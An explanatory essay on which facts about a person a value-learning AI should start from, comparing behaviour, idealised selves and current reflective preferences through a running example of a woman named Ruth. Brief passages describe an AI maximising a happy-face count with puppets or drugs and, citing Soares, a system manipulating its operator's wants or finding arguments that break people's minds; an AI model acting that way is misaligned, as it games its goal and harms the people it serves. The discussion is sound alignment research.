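# Current reflective preferences as the starting point for value learning, and the objection that the choice is arbitrary

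## What a value learner needs a starting point for

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from data such as their choices, their answers to questions, or their ratings of the system's output. Researchers turned to it because the obvious alternative, having a programmer write the goal in code, fails in ways that get worse as the system becomes more capable.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, illustrated this with an older proposal for a system that recognises happy faces, voices and postures and then acts to bring about as many of them as it can. In the situations people have lived through, nearly everything that looks happy is a human being of ordinary size whose happiness matters, but the goal is defined only by the count and leaves out size and moral worth. A system able to search far outside those situations would find that it could get the highest count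 by making vast numbers of small, easily made puppets. Forbidding puppets would not help much, because the system would still maximise the count by whatever other means it had, such as drugging people or stimulating their brains directly.

The way out that Soares considers resembles the way programmers get computers to recognise cats. It is hard, perhaps impossible, to write a formal test for cats in a video by hand, but people can build a system that learns the test from labelled examples. Daniel Dewey had proposed something similar for values in 2011, in a paper that the reference page *Value Learning* on the forum LessWrong quotes. His agent holds a pool of possible utility functions. A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. The agent gives each function a probability in the light of what it has observed, and then values an action by its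 expected score across the pool. In simplified notation, with $h$ for the history of observations and $a$ for an action:

$$V(a) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\; E[U \mid a]$$

Suppose a woman called Ruth scrolls a feed for two hours a night, but when she stops to think about her life, she says that she wants to write. After ten years of study, she might want something else. An agent of Dewey's kind has two candidate utility functions for her (the numbers are invented). On the scroller's function, an evening with the feed scores 10 and an evening of writing scores 4. On the writer's function, the feed scores 2 and writing scores 9. If the agent gives the scroller's function a probability of 0.6, the feed has the higher expected score, 6.8 to 6.0. At 0.5, writing has the higher score, 6.5 to 6.0. A small shift in probability therefore reverses what the agent does. That probability depends on whether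 the agent treats the two hours a night or the sentence about writing as evidence of her values. The agent can't learn which kind of evidence to believe by collecting more of both. Somebody has to decide that in advance by choosing a starting point, which is the set of facts about a person that a value-learning procedure takes as given when it begins.

### The ambitious version

A shortage of data makes this problem hard to identify, because almost any failure of a real system could be caused by too little data. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) avoids that difficulty by assuming that data is not scarce. It defines ambitious value learning as learning from human behaviour an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, for an AI system to maximise. The system is meant to outperform people, which it could not do by imitating them, so the function has to be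 good enough for a very capable system to pursue without further correction.

Shah assumes unlimited computing power and as much data as anyone could want, including data from experiments that nobody could run. For example, an experimenter can place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. These assumptions let him ignore several problems a real system could face. It might act on its utility function before the learning has settled, meet situations so unlike the data that the function no longer holds, or get stuck on a function that is better only than similar ones. He also assumes, without defending it, that an AI system maximises an explicit utility function, to see where that leads.

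If we grant all of it, someone could watch Ruth in a million invented lives, with or without a feed, and with a novelist or an accountant for a mother. They would know what she does in every life, but they would still have to decide which of those lives, and which of her actions in them, show what she values.

A single function may not be able to represent what a person values. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that human preferences obey such axioms. People may have no settled way of weighing one value against another (Ruth may have no fixed way to compare a restful evening with a finished novel), and a number leaves out the reasons behind a preference.

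Most published work uses the function anyway. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 87% rely on maximising utility, 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% neither define nor describe values. They also found that 53% treat values as static, but this figure is less reliable because the people classifying the papers agreed on that question only about half the time. The sample was drawn from citations to four much-cited papers, most of them on training with human feedback, so it represents that literature better than AI safety as a whole. A paper that never defines values still has a starting point, usually the choice a human or machine rater makes between two answers.

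### Three places to begin

A system that starts from Ruth's behaviour takes what she does as the evidence of what she wants. Economists speak of revealed preferences. Since nobody acts perfectly on their preferences, designers usually allow for noise, and the most common way of doing so, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, is a model called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, E[U(c)]\big)$$

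Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person makes choice $c$, $U$ is her utility function, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option, from zero (at random) towards infinity (without fail). Suppose that over thirty nights Ruth writes on three and scrolls her feed on the other twenty-seven. The odds for scrolling are nine to one, so $\beta$ times the expected utility advantage of scrolling is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. Under this model, her three nights of writing are the mistakes expected of someone who prefers scrolling. The system therefore gives her a feed with sharper recommendations and fewer interruptions.

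There is some reason to trust choices, because people are often bad at describing what they want. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively through choices than through written instructions. Many did not recognise which method served them better, and handed their decisions to the less accurate agent. But the paper leaves for later work the settings where stated and revealed preferences diverge and a person's true preferences may be unclear, as with Ruth's evenings. People also care about much more than their actions can show, as de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, so a system must predict the rest from a limited sample. He proposes inferring values from a person's other values as well as from behaviour. Even a complete record of choices would be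 compatible with many conflicting goals, according to a well-known impossibility result.

The second candidate is the idealised self, a hypothetical version of the person with more knowledge, time or skill in reasoning. Soares has this in mind when he discusses goals that the operators could not spell out, such as "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think". Coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known proposal of this kind, applies the idea to all of humanity. For Ruth, the system would model the woman she might be after ten years of study and act on that woman's wishes. If that hypothetical Ruth has lost interest in novels and wants to restore peat bogs, the system starts steering Ruth's evenings towards botany, which she has never asked about. Ruth could be as wrong about writing as she thinks she is about the feed, and her idealised self might correct the mistake.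 But she cannot confirm the result, because only her idealised self could do that, and it does not exist.

Reflective preferences are what a person now endorses wanting after thinking about it, including their chosen life goals. A system that starts there accepts what Ruth says about the writing. It shuts the feed at nine, opens her draft, finds her a reader, and treats the pull of the phone as an obstacle, as she does. It doesn't try to predict what she will want in ten years, but it does act on whatever she currently wants done about the chance that she will change her mind.

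One can ask Ruth for these preferences, but she may form them while answering, and her answer may depend on how she is asked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) presents a dialogue system that helps users work out their values, on the view that people in new contexts usually form preferences through reflection rather than already having them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, gather evidence that how a question is asked changes the answer. In a classic experiment, people favour a medical treatment when they hear its outcomes in terms of survival rather than deaths, although the probabilities are identical. Similarly, Ruth might mention a novel if asked what she would regret leaving undone, but rest if asked what her evenings are for. A designer who chooses reflective preferences must therefore also choose how to elicit them.

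Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layers of immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which coexist and can conflict. If they are right, Ruth's taste for the feed is as real as her wish to write. Psychology can show that she has both, but not which of them a system acting for her should serve.

### The three among other targets of alignment

In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things that designers might align an AI system with. He was thinking mainly of one person with one system. Applied to Ruth, the six are roughly as follows.

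| Target | What the system does | What Ruth gets |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do, taken literally | The feed, if she says "open the feed" |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by telling it | The feed, with the post she was looking for at the top |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | A better feed every night |
| Ideal preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Botany, if an informed Ruth would choose it |
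| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Sleep, health, company |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that | Help with her projects within moral limits |

Starting from behaviour corresponds to revealed preferences, and starting from the idealised self corresponds to ideal preferences. Current reflective preferences have no row of their own. They cover more than expressed intentions because they concern what Ruth wants from her life, not just what she means by a request. They differ from ideal preferences in that the system adds no facts or arguments that she lacks.

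Gabriel's objections to the neighbouring rows also apply in part to current reflective preferences. He points out that people prefer things that harm them, and that people who have had few opportunities learn to want little. Reflection helps with Ruth's two hours of scrolling, because she disowns them as soon as she thinks about them. It may not help someone who has adapted to a narrow life and sincerely endorses it after thinking it over. Ideal preferences would correct some of these mistakes, but somebody has to design the filter that corrects them, and a perfectly informed person can still want to hurt others.

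Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also drop personal preferences as the target. They would have a general-purpose assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by stakeholders. On either view, the designer asks what a system may properly do for someone like Ruth before asking which of her wants to maximise. A good assistant still has to know what she wants, so the designer still has to choose a starting point, but less depends on that choice.

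### Starting point and final standard

The final standard determines whether the learned values are right, and it can differ from the starting point. For example, a system could start from Ruth's scrolling history but treat it only as evidence about what a better-informed Ruth would choose. Her behaviour would then be the starting point, and her idealised self would be the final standard.

Current reflective preferences can fill both roles or only one. In one design, the system maximises them as they stand. If Ruth wants to write, it promotes her writing from then on. In another, her present views are only the starting point for revision. She says what sort of reading, company and argument she would trust to change her mind, the system provides it, and the views she endorses afterwards are the ones that count.

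Maximising Ruth's present preferences has the advantage that she is there to check them. It also gives the system less reason to manipulate her. Soares warns that a system built to satisfy its operator may score well by manipulating the operator into wanting things that are easier to provide. A system scored on what Ruth wants tonight gains nothing by making her easier to please tomorrow. The drawback is that this also locks in her mistakes, and a very capable system might keep arranging a writer's life for her after she has come to find writing a chore. Gabriel has a similar worry about whole societies. Because people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal, he thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

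Revising preferences can correct mistakes, provided there is a way to distinguish corrections from damage. Soares cautions that a powerful search for moral arguments that people approve of afterwards might find ones that cause a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. Asking Ruth afterwards whether the argument was valid is a poor test, because she will also approve of an invalid argument if it is persuasive enough. Anyone who defends her current preferences as a starting point therefore also needs to explain how they should be revised.

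People who treat current reflective preferences only as a starting point can answer the objection that the choice is arbitrary in a way that someone who would maximise those preferences directly cannot. If Ruth would reach the same conclusions from tonight's views as from last year's, or from her habits, it hardly matters where the process begins. A system that maximises tonight's views has no later stage at which different starting points could lead to the same conclusions, so the choice of tonight's views has to be justified by the views themselves.

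The arbitrariness objection is that no good reason favours the chosen starting point over others that would give different results. The system might have learned a different utility function if Ruth had grown up differently, if someone had asked her in another year, if the system had learned from another part of her, or if she had met the same arguments in another order. The objector wants to know why the utility function it did learn should count.

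## Why choices alone do not reveal goals

Of the three starting points, behaviour looks the least arbitrary. A designer who uses it doesn't have to rank Ruth's wishes or imagine a wiser Ruth, because the system infers what she wants from what she does. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse version, the system is given the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

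It begins by observing a person until it can predict what she will do in each situation. The complete rule that takes her from situations to actions is her policy, written $\pi$. The designer then assumes something about how she plans, meaning how she gets from what she wants to what she does. This is the planner, $p$, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Finally, the system searches for a reward function $R$ that the planner would turn into the policy it observed:

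$$p(R) = \pi$$

The earliest algorithms, from 2000 onwards, looked for a reward under which the person's policy scored higher than the alternatives. Most later work assumes that people are noisy planners, as described by Boltzmann rationality. Engineers often prefer learning the reward to copying the policy because a reward function is usually much shorter than a policy and carries over to new situations. For example, a system that has learned that a driver wants to reach the station by eight can find her a route she has never taken.

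### One policy, several sets of goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a system that doesn't know the planner but knows the policy perfectly, so further observation could teach it nothing. They found that any reward function is compatible with any policy $\pi$, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$.

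Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward in a reward function leaves the best action unchanged, so this ambiguity is harmless. Two different reward functions can also lead a person to behave the same way in one environment, but watching the person in other environments can separate them. More environments don't necessarily help when we don't know what kind of mistakes the person makes.

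Suppose Ruth's phone was beside her on the twenty-seven nights she scrolled, and she had put it in a kitchen drawer on the three nights she wrote. Her policy is to scroll when the phone is beside her and write when it is in the drawer. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit this policy.

| How Ruth plans | Her reward function | What a system serving that reward would arrange |
|---|---|---|
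| She picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for scrolling with the phone beside her and for writing with it in the drawer, 0 otherwise | The evenings she already has |
| She picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for those same actions, 0 otherwise | Writing with the phone beside her, scrolling when it is in the drawer |
| She follows her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
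| She picks the action with the highest reward, except that she always scrolls if the phone is beside her | 1 for writing, 0 for scrolling | Writing every night |

The top three rows are examples of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, applied to Ruth. The bottom row is the kind of pair they call reasonable, because it matches how people judge one another's mistakes. All four pairs predict that Ruth will spend her evenings the same way.

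A wrong guess can be expensive. Let $V_R^{\sigma}$ be the total reward that a system can expect under reward function $R$ if it follows policy $\sigma$, and $V_R^{*}$ the most that any policy could achieve. The difference between them is the system's regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which gives, for every policy $\sigma$,

$$\max_{R}\,\big(V_R^{*} - V_R^{\sigma}\big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{R,\,\sigma'}\big(V_R^{*} - V_R^{\sigma'}\big)$$

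Whatever the system does for Ruth, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function consistent with her behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can separate, and they usually prefer the simple ones. The hypothesis that Ruth reliably picks what she likes least seems contrived, so a preference for simplicity should rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the most general measure of simplicity they knew. The complexity $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

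Take the simplest pair $(p, R)$ that fits Ruth's policy. Applying $p$ to $R$ produces $\pi$, and a few more lines of code turn $\pi$ into any of the top three rows. The third row, for example, needs only the instruction to return $\pi$ whatever happens and a reward of zero. If $p_\pi$ is that planner and $c$ is the length of the extra code, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are about as simple as any explanation of Ruth can be, and the reasonable pair can be simpler by at most $c$. Reversing the signs in the bottom row also gives a pair in which Ruth hates writing and chooses whatever she likes least, except that she always scrolls if the phone is beside her. This pair fits the same evenings and takes almost no extra code, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

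Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In Ruth's case it needs only one exception, but a full account of a person would need a great many, along with the size of each. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include those differences. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person may judge the same choice differently on another day. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". But Armstrong and Mindermann's case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the inequality and the mirror image already stop simplicity from picking out the bottom row.

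The inequality depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the shortest program, but they would first have to know which pair was reasonable.

Another way to narrow down the planner is to treat biases as sensible uses of limited time and memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of this sort over Boltzmann noise. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to explain human biases as good planning for an ancestral environment. It would also require assuming that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they are not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a number omits the reasons behind a preference, and even a good model of the planner would not fix this. Ruth might scroll because she enjoys it, because she is too tired to write, or because a friend is waiting for a reply. A helpful system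 would respond differently in each case, but scrolling gets the higher number in all three.

### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Like Shah, he assumes the system has unlimited computing power and complete data, which in his case is a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy problem, and he thinks it remains wide open.

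Christiano argues that a model of human behaviour is usually better if it predicts better, but a perfect model of Ruth would only reproduce her behaviour, including her phone use. A system meant to do better than Ruth has to discard some of that behaviour. To identify which parts, it needs a mistake model, an assumption about which of a person's choices or statements are errors and which show their values. Christiano writes that the mistake model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

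We can't choose a mistake model by how well it predicts, because the four Ruths in the table predict equally well. Christiano also doesn't expect writing a mistake model to be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Most existing mistake models are simple, like Boltzmann noise, which treats a mistake Ruth makes on most nights as a preference. Researchers have built systems that infer specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the person's preferences. Such a system might recover Ruth's wish to write, but only because its designers had already decided that short-sightedness is a mistake.

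This matters less in narrow domains. The designers of a navigation system can safely assume that a driver who misses a turn still wants to get to the address she entered. Christiano accepts that simple mistake models work for driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for running a company or designing a city. Ruth's evenings involve only one person, but they too lack an agreed goal for judging which choices are mistakes.

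### Evidence from social media feeds

Social media shows the gap between people's choices and their considered wishes. Most platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, and judged by behaviour, this succeeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that moving people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement. When Meta tried more chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *Bonsai* (2025).

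For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; journal version in *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the tweets together and asked the user directly about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

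Users rated tweets chosen by the engagement-ranking algorithm only slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users' stated preferences therefore conflicted with their behaviour on politics, but not overall. The algorithm showed them political tweets that they engaged with but said they would rather not see.

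In an exploratory simulation, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's answers. The new timeline was less angry and less partisan, but largely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The simulation is weak evidence about what a full feed built on stated wishes would contain, because it had so few tweets to choose from and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them.

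Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied the gap in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged more with posts from those sources. The study can't show how common the gap is, since the researchers excluded people without one.

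Recent trials have also changed the feed itself. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, ran a ten-day trial with 15 people on YouTube Shorts. Everyone could write down what they wanted to see more or less of. Eight participants also got prompts to reflect while they scrolled, and software that kept steering the feed towards their stated wishes. The other seven had to take the initiative themselves. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49.3% of the feed in the first group and 20.3% in the second, and took up 58.7% and 21.0% of their viewing time. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they saw of what they wanted to avoid. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive because the sample was small and drawn from a university.

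People who got more of what they had asked for spent most of their time watching it. Anyone inferring their values from their earlier viewing would have seen only what they did with a different feed, just as Ruth's twenty-seven nights show only what she does with a phone beside her.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial, compared ways of asking people what they want. It had 400 people describe a feed they would like from posts on Bluesky. Half then described it again after an interview with a language model, and half after reading written guidance. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the first, and 23% had no preference. Of those given written guidance, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the first. The interviewed group also rated posts from their first feed lower than the guidance group rated theirs, perhaps because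 the interview had made them more exacting.

Popowski and colleagues did not include a feed ranked by engagement, so their trial shows that some statements of a wish are better than others, but not how any of them compares with behaviour. A trial that made this comparison could be much larger than theirs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a field experiment on rankings designed mainly to reduce polarisation, had 9,386 participants.

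### The case for behaviour

Behaviour still has value as evidence, because a designer who ignored it would often have almost nothing to learn from. Platforms have a great deal of behavioural data, and people rarely volunteer anything else. In the *Compass* trial, the seven participants who received no prompts made only one revision to their stated preferences between them in ten days, and one forgot that the system existed.

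Behaviour is also costly to fake. Ruth gives up two hours of her evening to scroll, but it costs her nothing to say that she wants to write. She may like being the sort of person who is writing a novel, and years without a page would be good evidence of that. The young adults who gave their coins to reliable news may likewise have been reporting what they thought they ought to want. Kim and colleagues were aware of this risk, and in the later interviews they asked participants to design a feed for an imaginary person instead of for themselves. Choices also did better than written instructions in *Should I State or Should I Show?*

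Behaviour can even be evidence about meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems cannot infer these from behavioural data, and that a system that respected them could hardly avoid asking users about them. The claim about inference is plausible for clicks and viewing times, but too strong for behaviour in general. On three nights Ruth put her phone in a drawer, and most people would take that as a sign that she wants to want the feed less. That inference relies on a mistake model. Someone else could say that putting the phone away was the mistake, and that she was right not to do it on the other twenty-seven nights.

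### What the missing assumption can be

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing a normative assumption. This is a belief about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply it. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows only from what is. People judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they clearly make such assumptions and share many of them. If Ruth's sister finds her on the sofa with her phone at midnight, she will probably think Ruth is tired, and it won't occur to her that Ruth hates novels. Armstrong's later proposal for constructing one person's utility function includes such assumptions from the start.

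Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't avoid the problem. A complete policy includes what she would say if asked, so "I want to write" is one more piece of behaviour to explain. A designer who starts from her reflective preferences assumes that her considered words report her values and that her scrolling doesn't. Starting from her habits means assuming something closer to the opposite. Starting from her idealised self means assuming that a better-informed Ruth would be right where the present one is wrong. The theorem shows that a designer needs some assumption of this sort, but it gives no reason to prefer any of the three. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying on people's own assessments of their values, which can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

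Behaviour is therefore not the neutral choice it appeared to be, but this doesn't favour reflective preferences. This matters most for the part version of the arbitrariness objection, which is about why Ruth's goals should count for more than her other wants. More data about Ruth won't answer it. There may still be good reasons for an assumption that the data can't supply, but anyone who chooses her goals or her habits as the starting point has to give those reasons.

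## Coherent extrapolated volition and the idealised self

A mistake model has to separate Ruth's errors from her values. One way is to count a choice as an error if she would take it back after learning more or thinking longer. Her idealised self then becomes the final standard, and one rule covers all her mistakes, including those nobody has noticed yet. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this rule for all of humanity, as the goal for an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world.

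### How the proposal changes a person

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he wants the diamond and would ask for B if he knew where it was.

In harder cases, an AI system would build a detailed model of Fred's mind, make four kinds of change to it, and work out what the changed Fred would want. Yudkowsky compares this to giving someone new knowledge, having them think for a year, and seeing what they believe after fifty more years of growing up. The system only predicts the result, so the real Fred doesn't go through any of it.

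| Change | Example from the proposal | What it might mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | She learns that "ten minutes" on the feed usually lasts two hours |
| Thinking faster | After an extra week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana | She realises that she could write before work and rest in the evening |
| Being more the person one wishes to be | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing, so his volition leaves the killing out | The pull of the phone counts for less, because she would rather not feel it |
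| Having grown up farther together | The model includes people's influence on one another, instead of each person deciding alone in a padded cell | She has spent years arguing with other writers, and with people who think novels are a waste of time |

The procedure also applies to itself. It leaves out any desire that Fred would not want it to include, and the extrapolated people can rewrite or replace the procedure. Yudkowsky therefore calls it an initial dynamic. It works out what people would want a very powerful AI system to do, and that might not involve extrapolating anyone.

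He offers some rough measures of how far to trust a result. Spread is unpredictability, as when half of the predictions have the extrapolated Ruth writing novels and the other half have her restoring peat bogs. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, she might miss the feed if she gave it up and resent it if she kept it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Ruth as she is now, and at the greatest distance her extrapolated wishes would make no sense to her. She would agree at once to putting the phone in a drawer, but she might need years of study to see the point of restoring peat bogs.

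Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should extrapolate Fred's wishes only a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of meddling. But Yudkowsky doesn't think a very powerful system would be helping Fred if it explained that his wish was fatal and then granted it anyway.

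### When extrapolated people agree

The system extrapolates the volitions of everyone alive and looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many of them, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The system should let people choose for themselves where their volitions don't cohere, and if those volitions cohere nowhere, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

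In the same paper, Yudkowsky moves these rules about agreement out of the initial dynamic. He worries that requiring broad agreement for every large change would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. The proposal therefore has no fixed formula for coherence, and a designer would have to choose one.

A later exposition, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, sets a more demanding standard for the extrapolated people. They know everything the AI system knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly. They also have better self-control, and the exposition acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. This is the arbitrariness objection applied to the parts of a person. If the idealised Ruth has the self-control to ignore her phone, somebody has already decided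 that her wish to write should take priority. The exposition also considers the method far too difficult for a first attempt at building advanced AI, and suggests it as a target that people could agree on for a later system.

### A version for one person

Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of indirect normativity, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. It can be applied to one person. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world $w$ as

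$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after an idealised process of reflection}$$

and the AI system should then choose the action $a$ that makes the expected value $E[U(w) \mid do(a)]$ as large as possible.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal precise. He did not consider it an adequate solution to AI control, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions.

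Under a definition like this, Ruth's two hours of scrolling and her sentence about writing are both evidence about the judgement she would make after reflection. An agent of Dewey's kind could not tell which to rely on, but an agent using this definition can weigh each by how well it predicts that judgement. This only works once somebody has specified the process of reflection, since a different process might give a different judgement.

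Yudkowsky rejected extrapolating each person separately as an initial dynamic, although he thought people might choose it later. With separate extrapolation, nobody's volition could change the rules for how people affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. Infants are another problem, because the wish for a baby to become an adult belongs to the parents and may not exist in the mind of a six-month-old. Extrapolating the baby from its own wishes could produce a very intelligent infant that never grows up in the ordinary sense. This is an extreme case of the time version of the objection, because the result depends on the age at which extrapolation begins.

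### The case for idealising

People often make mistakes by their own standards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has long found the idealised self an attractive standard, gives the example of a man who wants his puppy to be happy but would stop caring if he knew it was a robot with no feelings. Similarly, a woman may be passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and would give it up if she realised this. A system that maximised what either of them wants today would serve a wish they would reject if they knew the truth.

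Yudkowsky shares Gabriel's worry that whole societies can be wrong in the same way. He mentions slavery and racial segregation on American buses, and expects some ordinary practice of today to look just as bad later. In an example on Arbital, the ancient Greeks build a powerful AI system and tell it to arrange glorious deaths in battle. If it obeyed, their descendants would have to live with that goal.

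Yudkowsky checks his own choice by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely wanted to avoid ruining the future. He couldn't expect them to adopt his values, but he could advise them not to trust their present selves and to ask what they would want if they knew more and had grown up farther together with everyone else. He thinks they would give him the same advice, so he should follow it. The argument is persuasive against anyone who would fix their present values permanently, because they would not want their enemies to do the same.

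Coherent extrapolated volition is a weaker argument against starting from present values than against treating them as the final standard. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the final standard is what a person's idealised self would want, but the extrapolation starts from the person's present values. When a reader suggested looking for the "most desirable" volition, he replied that the system could only learn what "desirable" means by looking at the person who said it. He compares the extrapolation to a mountain climb that has to begin in "the foothills of your current self".

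### What makes a process of reflection ideal

We usually trust conditions of reflection because they lead to accurate answers. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to accept the result of a good method. The philosopher David Enoch has objected that idealised values have no such justification. We trust one person over another about the time because that person's judgement is more accurate. But if something is valuable only because an idealised person would want it, there is no independent fact about value for that person to get right, and we need some other reason to prefer calm reflection to anger or hypnosis.

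Carlsmith develops this into three problems, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Circularity arises if we ask the idealised self which process of idealisation to use. He compares this to telling a group divided over the best voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. Requiring that a process produce someone who approves of it doesn't help, because brainwashing can pass that test too. Someone could brainwash Ruth into caring only about paperclips and being grateful for the change.

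Yudkowsky avoided the circle by starting from a fixed definition. The system first works out what Ruth would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. It then works out what better definition this wiser Ruth would give, and repeats the process. The programmers still have to choose the first definition, and Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final ones.

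The problem of indeterminacy is that many processes of idealisation may look equally good but lead to different values. Carlsmith describes how someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca, and start spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have become a different person. Eventually giving him all the information may not undo this, because what he learns first could affect how he judges the rest. This is the arbitrariness objection applied to the path of reflection, and experiments on order effects give it some support.

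Defenders of idealisation can reply that the possible results have a lot in common. Carlsmith himself expects that hardly any of his idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so he can still call those things mistakes. Yudkowsky is also willing to accept any of several endpoints, as long as each is a good place to live. This reply is strong when the alternative is disaster, but it is less help to Ruth, who would have a good life either writing novels or restoring peat bogs and wants to know which to choose.

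Carlsmith's third problem, passivity, concerns how people relate to their idealised selves. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and seemed to think he would then have to accept Voldemort's values. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject them, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, Ruth may partly make herself a writer by deciding to write, so she doesn't have to discover whether she really is one.

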